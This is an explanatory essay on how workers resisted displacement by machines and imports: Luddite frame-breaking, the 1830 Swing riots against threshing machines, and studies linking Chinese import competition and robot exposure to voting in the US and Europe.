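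Nottingham's hosiers made further concessions in November 1811. They moved the March prices closer to what the knitters wanted, and some firms in the silk trade added sixpence a pair for black silk stockings. In early December they offered to consider further proposals if the violence ended. The violence eased briefly, but it then became clear that many hosiers would ignore any agreement, and by early January attacks were widespread again.

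Nobody could make the hosiers who undercut the rest keep to an agreement. A firm that paid the agreed price lost business to one that didn't, so in a falling market each agreement lasted only as long as the undercutters were afraid. The knitters therefore asked Parliament to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812.

Later attacks brought no comparable gains. In June 1816 James Towle led a party from Nottinghamshire to Loughborough, where they broke 54 lace machines at Heathcoat and Boden's factory. The University of Nottingham links the raid to a wage cut. Towle and several accomplices were executed. Heathcoat moved production to Tiverton in Devon, and lace continued to be made by machine. British History Online's *The City of Leicester* describes stocking knitters' wages as becoming less and less adequate over the generation before an official inquiry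 reported in 1845.

The seven months were a success for collective bargaining by riot, but they provide little evidence about displacement except in the cut-up trade, where hosiers were replacing skilled men with cheaper workers. The attacks must have stopped some production in that trade for a time, since most of the broken frames were wide ones, but it is unknown how many men kept skilled work as a result. A few hosiers also took back the frames they had rented out in the villages, to keep them safe, which left the people who had rented them with no work.

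### The croppers by 1817

The best figures on the croppers come from a petition that cloth-dressers in and around Leeds sent to the House of Commons, which Hansard prints under 11 February 1817. In 1806, it says, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills and no more than 100 pairs of shears driven by machinery. By 1817 it had 72 gig mills and 1,462 pairs of shears. The petitioners also reported how many of their number had work:

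| Date | No work | Some work | Full work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 August 1816 | 1,043 | 1,380 | 922 |
| 28 October 1816 | 1,166 | 1,352 | 860 |
| 3 February 1817 | 1,170 | 1,445 | 763 |

By February 1817 fewer than a quarter of these men had full work, and those with some work averaged five to ten shillings a week. The petitioners wanted Parliament to restrain the machines, and they complained that the law stopped them from taking their skills abroad. Lord Lascelles, who presented the petition, had told them not to expect much on either point. The reformer Henry Brougham sympathised with them about emigration but said any check on machinery would be "as impolitic as it would be impracticable".

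The petitioners had good reason to make things look bad, and not all their arguments are believable. They claimed that machines dressed cloth no more cheaply than hands did, which is hard to reconcile with the purchase of 1,362 more pairs of powered shears. Machines were also not the only cause of the unemployment. The end of the war had brought a slump and, by Griffin's account, returned nearly a third of a million soldiers to the labour market. But the machine counts are probably about right, because they are specific and the 1806 figures came from evidence given to Parliament.

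If so, the number of powered shears grew by an average of about 28% a year over a period that included the Luddite attacks. That rules out a long delay like the one the West of England shearmen may have won, but not a short one. The petition gives no count between 1806 and 1817, so the average could easily include a pause of a year or two. Randall reports that after the spring of 1812 the master dressers made no attempt to put their frames back, but does not say when they changed their minds.

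The February figures add up to 3,378 croppers. If there were about as many jobs to protect in 1812, delaying every frame in the county by a year would have saved about 3,400 job-years. The real figure for each year of delay must be well below that, because the big mills never stopped, and many croppers were short of work in 1812 not because of frames but because merchants had more than £1 million of unsold cloth in their warehouses.

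According to the croppers' petition, machinery had spread rapidly over the previous seven or eight years, so the spread began around the time Parliament repealed the old statutes. Before the repeal, a doubtful law and the constant threat of trouble seem to have held the frames back better than open attacks did afterward.

### Power looms and the riots of 1826

In Lancashire and Cheshire the weavers destroyed one steam-weaving factory, put another out of action and won no concession on the use of power looms. The 170 looms at Westhoughton were a serious loss for the industry at the time, but any effect of the 1812 attacks on the number of power looms in Britain had disappeared within a few years. Edward Baines, in his 1835 history of the cotton trade, put that number at about 2,400 in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and 55,500 in 1829.

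As power looms arrived, handloom weavers' pay fell, but their numbers held up at first. By the usual estimates, cotton still had around 240,000 handloom weavers in the late 1820s, about as many as in 1820. Plain weaving was cheap and easy to learn, and weavers who could find no other work accepted lower and lower rates, which kept the handloom competitive for a while. Job losses in the trade therefore came well after the weavers had been harmed.

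In April 1826, during another slump, weavers around Accrington, Blackburn and Chatterton spent three days breaking power looms. They destroyed about 1,000, several times as many as the Lancashire Luddites had, in the largest attack on power looms of the period. But if looms spread at a steady rate between Baines's counts for 1820 and 1829, Britain had roughly 35,000 by then and was adding more than 5,000 a year, so the weavers destroyed only as many as the industry was installing every ten weeks or so.

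### How complete the failure was

The Luddites failed almost completely against the power loom. Burton's announcement is the only known case of an owner giving way, and it made no difference to the trade as a whole. The usual verdict of complete failure is less accurate for Yorkshire, where the croppers cleared frames out of most small workshops in six weeks, although the mills that mattered most kept theirs. The Midlands knitters got seven months of better pay. Binfield lists "some wage and usage concessions" among the reasons Luddism ended, along with spies, soldiers, cheaper food and the lifting of the British trade restrictions that had provoked the Americans.

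Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, objects to judging the Luddites by what happened later. He argues that croppers and stockingers lived through the upheaval, as their critics did not, and that their hopes were valid in terms of their own experience. This is a fair defence of their motives. It also supports counting gains that lasted only a few months, since a season at the old rates of pay was worth having when bread was expensive, though it doesn't make those gains any larger. At most, perhaps, Luddism slowed displacement for a short time where owners had bought machines unwillingly, and hardly at all where they were committed to them.

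Some of the effect can't be measured. Nobody recorded the frames that owners considered buying but didn't, and if Randall is right that fear was already slowing the adoption of the shearing frame before 1812, the croppers achieved part of their effect before they had broken anything. We also can't separate fear from bad trade as reasons why a small master put his frame away that spring.

Private records occasionally show machine owners acting out of fear. Navickas quotes the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, who wrote on 26 April 1812 that many of his neighbours had taken down their threshing machines, although he believed that no farm worker in the area was out of a job. Tomlinson thought them foolish and kept his own machine. A week later he noted that he had run it for two days and that it was still undamaged.

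## The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 and the threshing machine

Matthew Tomlinson's neighbours dismantled their threshing machines in 1812, three years before the first recorded case of a crowd breaking one. In 1830 farm labourers broke hundreds of them in the Swing riots, named after threatening letters signed "Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) describes the riots as the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Some historians believe the rioters kept threshing machines out of use in many districts for about ten years. If so, the Swing riots did far more than Luddism to slow the displacement of workers by machines.

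### Threshing as winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Before the machine, men did it in barns through the winter, beating the harvested stalks with a flail, a stick joined loosely to a longer handle. The work was hard, dusty and monotonous, but it paid wages when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth report that it provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. They quote a landowner from Canterbury whose parish had 23 barns and no machines, and where at least fifteen men could expect to thresh until May.

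Andrew Meikle of East Lothian in Scotland built the first effective threshing machine in 1786. Macdonald, in *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine*, explains that the stalks passed between two small rollers, and then beaters on a large revolving drum struck them. Horses usually supplied the power. Caprettini and Voth estimate that horse-driven machines raised output per worker about fivefold on average, and water-driven ones tenfold. By 1850 six men with a two-horse machine could thresh 160 bushels of wheat in a ten-hour day, while a man with a flail managed five or six. Farmers often had women and children feed the machine because they cost less, so many men lost the work altogether.

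The machine cost £100 or £150, at a time when £15 was an exorbitant price for a plough or a cart. Collins finds in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that by 1815 it was standard on most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland. Farmers in the south, where labour was plentiful in winter, were slower to buy it. By 1834, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in places that had adopted the machine than in places that had not, but summer unemployment was the same. The true effect was probably larger, because many of those machines were broken or standing idle by then.

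### From Kent to Wiltshire

Labourers had objected to the machine from the start. In 1791 a farmer at Wimbledon, then a village outside London, bought one and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops as well as his own, and local men threatened to burn it. Crowds broke threshing machines in East Anglia in 1816 and again in 1822, when they destroyed or dismantled at least twenty in four days around Shimpling in Norfolk. Some small farmers supported the crowds because they could not afford the machines their larger rivals used. One, named Goose, bribed men to break a machine at Ditchingham.

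The Swing riots began in the Elham Valley in east Kent. According to Griffin, a group of labourers, artisans and small farmers went round the local farms and warned the owners to stop using their threshing machines. Some owners stopped, but on 24 August 1830 about two dozen men broke the machine of one who had not. Over the next four weeks the gang grew and ranged more widely. The magistrates first met to discuss the matter on 22 September.

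The court then gave the machine-breakers four days in gaol, although it could have transported them for seven years. Two clergymen, one of them a magistrate, had compromised themselves in the affair, and the court feared reprisals if it imposed the maximum. Workers elsewhere took the sentence as vindication. Machine-breaking spread through east Kent, and around Maidstone people began to march for higher wages.

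In November the riots moved west, and the demands varied from place to place. In the Weald, the wooded country of Kent and Sussex, labourers wanted better wages and poor relief, and farmers offered to support them if they helped get the Church's tithes reduced. Few people there attacked machines. In Hampshire, Berkshire and Wiltshire, threshing machines were the main target. Crowds in Hampshire also wrecked two works that made machinery. The Wiltshire rising lasted from 19 to 25 November. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, counted 97 machines destroyed in Wiltshire, 75 in Berkshire and 45 in Hampshire, but Griffin thinks their figures are much too low. Later researchers put the number of threshing machines attacked across the country in the second half of 1830 at 514.

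Troops, mounted volunteers and special constables ended most of the open rioting by December. The government set up special courts for five southern counties, which heard 992 cases and passed 227 death sentences, five of which were carried out. Caprettini and Voth's figure of 252 death sentences is probably the total for all courts. Across all the counties affected, 1,976 cases led to 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and the transportation of 505 people to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania. Griffin calls this the largest single act of transportation ever.

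### Whether the machines caused the riots

Labourers had many other grievances in 1830. The spring and summer had been unusually wet and the harvest was poor. Enclosure had taken away the common land where many families kept a cow or a few sheep, and poor relief had become less generous. The economists Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth also point to Irish immigration, which put further pressure on farm incomes. News of revolutions in France and Belgium may have encouraged people to act. The first threshing machine in West Sussex had been running for nearly forty years when crowds began to break them there. Griffin argues that in many villages the machine had become a symbol of the labourers' poverty, and that the riots gave them a chance to attack it.

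Caprettini and Voth wanted to measure how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They had riot records for 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, but nobody had made a list of the machines. So they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from January 1800 to July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, some for farms that came with a machine and some from manufacturers who named their customers. They added the machines mentioned in a series of official farming surveys. Between 1830 and 1832, riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes where they found a machine, compared with 13.6% of the parishes where they found none.

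This does not prove that the machines were responsible, because farmers chose where to use them. A farmer with angry neighbours might have avoided buying one, which would make the machines' effect on the riots look smaller than it was. Some third factor could also have led to both machines and riots. The ideal test would have been to hand out threshing machines at random in 1800 and count the riots thirty years later. Economists who cannot run such an experiment look for an instrumental variable, which here means something that varied between places effectively at random, affected how many machines each place had, and could not have affected the riots in any other way.

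Caprettini and Voth used soil type to find differences in machine adoption that were unrelated to how discontented labourers were. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, so farmers bought machines mainly where they grew wheat. They preferred to sow wheat on lighter ground because British clay soils hold water and are hard to work. Parishes with a lot of clay therefore had fewer machines.

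The calculation has two steps. In their main estimate, a parish that was entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than an otherwise similar parish with none. It also had 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, the missing machines must explain the missing riots, and each machine accounts for

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

Without the instrument, the same data give fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth think this figure is too low, partly because farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble and partly because many machines are missing from the records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever had one advertised.

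But the estimate of 6.4 riots per machine looks too high. The data contain about 600 machines, which would imply more than 3,800 riots, when there were only about 3,000 in all. Missing machines can't explain the excess, because if the records included only one machine in nine, each machine would have caused a ninth as many riots and the total would be the same. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10 riots per machine, and the lower end is believable. The evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the evidence for how many they caused.

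Even that conclusion holds only if soil affected unrest solely through threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth checked this as well as they could, and found that parishes with light and heavy soils were similar in population density, the share of people who worked on farms, the amount of land under grain and spending on the poor. These parishes had also been about equally peaceful before 1830. Irish immigration is harder to rule out because there were no parish figures for it. If Irish workers came mainly to harvest wheat, they would have been most numerous on the same light soils as the machines, and the method would wrongly attribute some of the anger at low wages to the machines.

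The link between threshing machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of the country nearest to the fifteen main manufacturing centres as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth think this is because a labourer who lost his winter work could move to a town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, leaving labourers little but wages to live on. Both results are tentative because they come from simple comparisons. The soil instrument was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

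Both sides of the argument can be largely right. About 1,350 parishes, or 14%, had a riot, and people attacked threshing machines in fewer than a quarter of those. Most of the unrest was apparently about something else, although a man who burned a rick may also have been thinking of the threshing work he had lost. The machines made a riot about twice as likely, but the bad harvest and the news from Kent better explain why the riots happened in 1830 and not in 1825.

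### What happened to the machines

Griffin considers the fate of the threshing machine Swing's greatest success. In many districts, he writes, it did not come back into general use until the start of the 1840s. Hobsbawm and Rudé thought the machines never returned on the old scale.

That second claim can't be right for the whole century, since Collins finds that by the 1880s machines threshed nearly all of Britain's grain, mostly by steam. He also dates the recovery earlier than Griffin does, saying that machines spread faster after 1835. The two accounts are compatible if some districts recovered several years before others. Together they suggest a delay of five to ten years.

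Much of the effect came from farmers whose machines nobody had touched. Collins reports that many put them aside voluntarily to placate the labourers, and that others did so on their landlords' orders. Some farmers who had lost a machine tried to repair or replace it, and Griffin says they suffered arson attacks over the following months and years. Arson helps to explain why the effect outlasted the riots. One person could set a fire at night without any organisation, and soldiers who could break up a crowd or guard a mill, as they had at Rawfolds, could not watch every barn and rick in southern England. Attacks on threshing machines were rare by the mid-1830s, according to Griffin because so few machines were left.

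Farmers remained cautious after the riots, and Collins says that employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. In the 1840s some tried small hand-powered threshing machines, perhaps because the larger ones would have put too many men out of work at once. Many used a machine only for their wheat and kept the flail for barley. Collins attributes this to the same motive, but Hobsbawm and Rudé wrote that barley and oats were cheaper to thresh by hand, so it is hard to tell whether farmers kept the flail for barley out of caution or to save money.

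Caprettini and Voth (2017) made one statistical claim of a much longer effect. In the abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of their article, they wrote that in areas affected by the riots "technology adoption and patenting rates slowed down for decades thereafter", but they gave no figure for the slowdown there. The sentence was still in the abstract in October 2019, but it is missing from the abstract of the manuscript that Caprettini and Voth (2019) completed that December, and the claim does not appear in the published article. They did not necessarily retract it, since they had to shorten a 70-page discussion paper to a 16-page article.

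There are still good reasons to be wary of this claim. Newspaper advertisements are a poor guide to machine use after 1830, because a farmer who feared arson would hardly want to advertise that he had a threshing machine. Riot areas also differed from the rest of the country. They were mostly southern grain districts with too little winter work, and even without the riots, their farmers might have been slow to adopt new machinery and their inhabitants slow to patent it.

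The soil method worked well for studying what caused the riots, but it can't solve this problem. Soil affected machine use directly, both before and after 1830, so the method can't isolate the part of the change that was due to unrest. Distance from Elham is a possible instrument for rioting, because places nearer the first outbreak had more riots. But Kent and Lancashire differed in so many other ways that distance alone would not be convincing. The claim that adoption slowed for decades is best treated as a hypothesis until someone publishes the evidence in full.

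### Was the machine worth owning anyway?

The main rival explanation is that southern labour was too cheap for threshing machines to be profitable. If so, farmers hardly needed the machines, and the riots were only a small part of the reason they gave them up.

The machine's history before 1830 supports this. Macdonald shows that it spread outwards from south-east Scotland, then slowed in the grain counties of south-east England, where farmers grew a great deal of wheat and should have wanted it. He doubts that Meikle's patent was the obstacle, since the fee was ten guineas and many local builders never paid it. Farmers also could not be sure what they were buying. The cost of threshing a quarter of grain (eight bushels) with three apparently similar four-horse machines ranged from less than threepence to more than a shilling, and these figures came from the machine's supporters.

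The poor law made threshing machines even less attractive. Each parish had to support its own unemployed out of a local tax, which farmers paid. A farmer who replaced his threshers with a machine saved their wages, but he and his neighbours then had to pay for the men's relief. Collins mentions parishes that subsidised farmers who agreed to use the flail. One Northamptonshire farmer explained that because his parish was crowded and short of work, he used his machine only when his men preferred some other job. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who had defended machinery in 1816, wrote in 1831 that threshing machines were "by no means a profitable concern".

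Cheap labour explains well why southern farmers had bought so few threshing machines by 1830, but it explains less well why those who owned one stopped using it that winter. They had already paid for the machine and only had to cover the cost of horses and a small crew to run it. In November 1830 frightened farmers were also agreeing to raise wages, which should have made a machine more useful. And if the machines had been worthless, nobody would have tried to repair or replace them while arsonists were about.

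The recovery after 1835 is harder to interpret. Collins links it closely to a growing need for workers on farms. That fits both the cheap-labour and the deterrence explanations, because farmers who are short of hands have more reason to buy machines and labourers with enough work have less reason to burn them. We therefore cannot tell from the date of the recovery which obstacle had been holding the machines back.

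The two most likely worked together. A machine that saved a southern farmer only a little money was not worth the risk of losing a year's harvest to fire. The riots probably explain most of the drop in the first few years and a smaller part of the delay after that.

The employment saved can be estimated very roughly in job-years. The Canterbury landowner's parish had winter threshing for about fifteen men. With a machine that made each worker five times as productive, three could have done the work, so twelve would have lost half a year's employment, or six job-years in total every year. If all 320 parishes where people attacked machines were like his, keeping the machines out saved about 1,900 job-years annually, or some 9,600 over five years and 19,000 over ten. The estimate is likely to be too high for those parishes, because his probably grew more grain than most and cheap labour also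 helped keep machines out. But it leaves out every farmer who put his machine away without being attacked.

The labourers were punished severely for this. Besides the executions and prison terms, 505 people were sent to a penal colony on the other side of the world. Even at seven years each, the maximum for breaking a machine, their sentences add up to more than 3,500 years.

### Wages, allotments, votes and poor relief

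The rioters' other gains were mostly smaller or shorter-lived. Farmers and magistrates in many places promised higher wages and more generous relief while the crowds were gathered, but many broke their promises once the soldiers arrived. By 4 December 1830, a group of road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex was marching to the magistrates at Petworth to complain that their parish had broken its agreement.

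Allotments, small plots that landowners let to labourers to grow some of their own food, lasted longer. Griffin, drawing on the historian Jeremy Burchardt, dates the effective start of the allotment movement to late 1830, when Swing prompted many landowners to set land aside. This compensation may have made it easier for farmers to bring back the machines, since a family that grew its own potatoes had less to fear from a winter without threshing work, though there is no direct evidence of this.

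The riots also seem to have influenced national politics. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used the same riot records to study the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave parliamentary seats to growing towns and the vote to more men with property. They found that constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. They argue that voters who had seen the violence at first hand came to prefer concessions to the risk of revolution. The reform did little for the farm labourers themselves. Most of them could not vote until 1884, so they could not use the more representative Parliament to oppose the threshing machine.

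In 1834 Parliament passed the New Poor Law, which hurt the labourers. It followed a royal commission on the poor laws that the government had appointed in 1832, probably with the riots still in mind. The law aimed to stop parishes from supporting able-bodied people in their own homes and to offer them the workhouse instead. Collins suggests that it also had an unexpected benefit for labourers, because keeping a whole family in a workhouse was so expensive that employers often found it cheaper to keep a man on through the winter. In five Norfolk poor-law districts the number of able-bodied men on relief fell by 20% between 1835 and 1840. Some of those men had no doubt found work, but others may have preferred going hungry at home to entering the workhouse.

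## The China trade shock: how lost factory jobs changed votes

Unlike most of the labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830, the factory workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports from the 1990s on could vote, and few of them rioted. Their backlash shows up mainly in election results, which researchers can compare with job losses in each area.

Imports can displace workers in much the same way as machines do. If shops replace American chairs with cheaper Chinese ones, or an American chair factory installs robots, chair-makers lose work while everyone who buys a chair saves a little.

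The comparison between trade and automation has limits. Chinese imports hit particular industries, and therefore particular towns, very hard, while the effects of technology have spread across wealthy cities full of office workers as well as factory towns. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this concentration made the losses from trade so visible politically. Robots also tend to strengthen the firms that buy them. The economist Italo Colantone points out in an article from Bocconi University that import competition led to the decline of whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots are successful and could in principle help to pay for redistribution. A government can also tax foreign goods at its border, but if it restricts a machine, its own firms have to compete with foreign firms that still use it.

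### Measuring a local trade shock

US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in constant dollars. So much else changed in those years that national figures can't show how many jobs were lost to these imports. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) instead compared the 722 commuting zones that make up the mainland United States. A commuting zone is a group of counties where most residents also work.

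They worked out each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from the industries it already had. In simplified notation, the exposure of zone *i* is

exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ / *L*ᵢ)

Here *L*ᵢⱼ is the number of workers in industry *j* in the zone, *L*ⱼ is the number in that industry nationally, *L*ᵢ is the total number of workers in the zone, and Δ*M*ⱼ is the rise in US imports from China in that industry. The formula allocates each industry's extra imports to zones in proportion to their share of the industry's jobs. It then adds up a zone's amounts across industries and divides by the number of workers in the zone.

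Suppose that over ten years furniture imports from China rise by $3 billion and food imports by $500 million, in a country with 200,000 furniture workers and 500,000 food workers. Two invented zones have 100,000 workers each, 20,000 of them in factories:

| | Zone A | Zone B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Furniture workers | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Food workers | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Slice of the extra furniture imports | 5%, or $150 million | 1%, or $30 million |
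| Slice of the extra food imports | 2%, or $10 million | 3.6%, or $18 million |
| Exposure per worker | $1,600 | $480 |

The zones have the same number of factory jobs, but A is more than three times as exposed because it makes more furniture. Exposure in real zones also varied mostly because of what their factories made. The share of jobs in manufacturing explained less than a quarter of the variation.

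Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would create local jobs and hide some of the damage from imports. Autor and colleagues therefore used China's exports to eight other rich countries as an instrumental variable, as Caprettini and Voth used soil. Those exports reflect China's growing capacity more than American demand.

### How many jobs went

An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced factory employment by about 0.6% of the working-age population. If zones A and B each had 150,000 people of working age, and imports per worker rose by $1,000 more in A than in B, A would lose about 900 more factory jobs.

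The difference between A and B is realistic. Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure had about $1,000 more in new imports per worker than a zone at the 25th percentile. Its factory workforce shrank by an extra 4.5%, and the share of its adults in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points. Autor and colleagues found no significant sign that people moved away, but many went onto benefits. In exposed places, federal disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme set up to help workers who lose their jobs to imports.

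Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition cost 1.53 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, about a fifth of the decline in manufacturing employment relative to population. This cautious figure covers only the imports they could attribute to China's own expansion, and counting all the import growth would roughly double it. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and three other economists later estimated a loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and other local businesses.

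The national totals are less certain than the local comparisons. Economists can see from the data that one area lost more jobs than another, but to get a national total, they have to assume how the second area would have fared without the imports.

### American elections

In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor and colleagues used a similar measure to study elections from 2000 to 2016. They again compared a district more exposed than three quarters of the country with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House of Representatives rose by 13 percentage points more in the more exposed district. Moderate Democrats suffered most of the corresponding losses.

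Conservative Republicans gained in counties exposed to Chinese imports where most people of voting age were non-Hispanic whites. In other exposed counties, liberal Democrats gained, mostly from moderates in their own party. Exposure had little effect on the Republicans' overall share of the House vote, but they gained seats by winning more of the close races.

The margins of error are wide. The 13-point estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence of realignment "strong though not definitive".

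In presidential elections, the same difference in exposure raised the Republican share of the two-party vote by about one percentage point. In *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure on the 2016 Presidential Election*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. They stress that this calculation is restrictive because it holds everything else fixed, including the choice of candidates. Donald Trump won Michigan by fewer than 11,000 votes, so many other small influences could also have decided the result there.

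A team led by the economist Yi Che studied elections from 1992 to 2008 and found that greater exposure to Chinese imports had helped the Democrats. Perhaps voters supported whichever party seemed more likely to protect them from imports. Democrats in Congress were then more willing to restrict trade, and by 2016 Trump was promising to do so. This explanation is incomplete, because Autor and colleagues found a shift towards the Republicans by 2008.

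James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found in 2015 that import competition made members of the House more likely to vote for protectionist trade bills, whichever party held the seat. Job losses led to grievance and then to political action, so to that extent the backlash loop worked.

But the delay was long, and the surge was largely over before voters had much effect on policy. China's manufacturing exports grew 11.5 percentage points a year faster than the world's between 2000 and 2010, but only 2.8 points faster between 2010 and 2016. Exposed districts began to clearly favour Republican House candidates in 2010, and broad tariffs on Chinese goods came only in 2018.

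### Brexit and the European radical right

Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, applied the same kind of formula to 167 regions of Great Britain. They calculated each region's exposure from its industries in 1989 and the growth of Chinese imports from 1990 to 2007, then compared it with the region's vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a region and the average), the Leave vote was about two percentage points higher.

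Cardiff was among the regions less exposed to Chinese imports, while the nearby Gwent Valleys were among the most exposed. This difference predicts a Leave vote 4.5 percentage points higher in the Gwent Valleys, but the actual gap was 16 points. If the estimate is right, the trade shock contributed to the gap, but other causes explain most of it.

Service workers, whose jobs did not compete directly with Chinese goods, reacted about as strongly as everyone else. Retired people were the exception. Colantone and Stanig infer that people voted based on the state of their region rather than their own finances, which political scientists call sociotropic voting.

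Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 elections in fifteen Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of regional exposure to Chinese imports raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms, but not relative to the radical right's average share of 5%.

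Colantone and Stanig also offer a theory of why voters turned right instead of asking for more generous welfare. After the Second World War, Western governments offered people insurance and redistribution in return for accepting open trade. As capital became more mobile, it became harder to tax, which made promises of compensation less believable. Parties that combined protection from imports with lower taxes and nationalism could then win over people who had given up on compensation. Colantone and Stanig think such parties might eventually end globalisation or even reverse it, which would be a balancing feedback on a very large scale.

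### Status, statistics and other objections

The political scientist Diana Mutz argued in 2018 that Trump's supporters were worried about status, not money. She used surveys of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. Changes in people's own finances did little to predict who moved towards Trump. A sense of threat predicted it better, whether the threat was to the standing of groups such as whites, Christians and men or to America's dominance in the world.

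This is good evidence against the simple story that laid-off workers voted for Trump to get their jobs back. It is weaker evidence against the trade studies, because people may vote on the state of their region even if their own income hasn't changed. The timing is also a problem for Mutz's argument. Autor and colleagues estimate that the Republican gain in exposed counties from 2000 to 2008 was nearly as large as the gain from 2000 to 2016. If so, a survey that began in 2012 would have missed most of it.

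A failing local economy may also be part of why people feel their status is threatened. Niskanen Center's *Did Chinese Trade Competition Increase Nativism and Elect Trump?* describes research by James Bisbee, who found that people living near businesses hurt by Chinese competition became more negative about immigration as well as trade. *Local economic shocks from globalisation* (Rickard and Scheve, 2021) reports a similar pattern in Britain, where places hit by such shocks showed more authoritarian attitudes and more support for Brexit. Losing a factory can therefore change votes by changing cultural attitudes, and treating those attitudes as a rival explanation understates the effect of trade.

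The statistical objections arise from the exposure measure, which economists call a shift-share design because it combines national shifts (the growth of imports in each industry) with local shares (the mix of industries in each place). Two furniture towns a thousand miles apart may rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to China, so they don't count as two independent pieces of evidence. In 2019 Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed how serious this could be by replacing real industry shocks with random numbers. The usual tests should have found a false effect 5% of the time, but in some cases they found one 55% of the time.

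The effect on factory jobs is strong enough to remain statistically significant with wider margins of error. Several of the American voting results barely pass the ordinary significance tests, so wider margins could make them insignificant.

One critic also disputed the job losses themselves. Cafe Hayek (2017), an economics blog, quotes the critic, who reanalysed the data from *The China Syndrome* and concluded that the weak economy of 2000 to 2007 had biased the results. Autor and colleagues had estimated the 1990s and the 2000s separately and found substantial factory job losses in both. They had also checked that the zones later most exposed to Chinese imports were not already losing factory jobs much faster in the 1970s and 1980s. But the criticism had some merit. When Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel allowed manufacturing areas to follow a different trend in each period,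 the estimated effect shrank by about half but did not disappear. Chinese imports almost certainly eliminated many factory jobs, though perhaps considerably fewer than 1.5 million.

### Robots and votes

Industrial robots seem to have had a similar effect on voting. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that support for Trump had risen more in parts of the United States with greater exposure to robots. They calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. Autor and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about Chinese imports in those states. Both could be right, because in an election that close, several causes can each be large enough to change the result.

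The European evidence is more detailed. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Robots create winners and losers within the same town, which a comparison of regions can miss, so Anelli and colleagues estimated exposure person by person. They combined three things:

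- the occupations a person like this would probably have had before the robots arrived
- how easily a machine could do those jobs
- how fast the country was adopting robots

Using the older pattern of jobs lets researchers count workers whom automation has already displaced. A man who lost a factory job to a robot and now drives a van would look unexposed if researchers considered only his current work.

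People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after Anelli and colleagues controlled for nativism, status threat and exposure to globalisation. An earlier working paper by Anelli and his co-authors found that exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics. Their lower confidence could weaken a backlash, because people who think political action is pointless have less reason to organise.

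How displaced workers react may depend on whether they have a union. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he suspects that the decline of unions partly explains why voters turned to the right, though he and his colleagues were still collecting the data to test this. His explanation would fit the history of the Wiltshire shearmen, whose union directed their anger at the clothiers who owned the machines. Displaced workers without a union can still vote, but they have no organised way to put pressure on their employer.

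### Blaming the wrong cause

A vote for the radical right does not by itself make robots more expensive to use. These parties campaigned mainly on immigration and national sovereignty and hardly mentioned robots. If workers displaced by machines blame foreigners, the backlash loop breaks because their anger, however strong, does not lead to action against the machines.

The political scientist Nicole Wu looked for this mistake in a large 2016 survey of Americans. Workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free-trade agreements and more supportive of restricting immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations of such views. Wu concludes that people tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad while discounting the effects of technology. But some of the workers may have been right to worry about trade, because jobs that are easy to automate are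 often also easy to move abroad.

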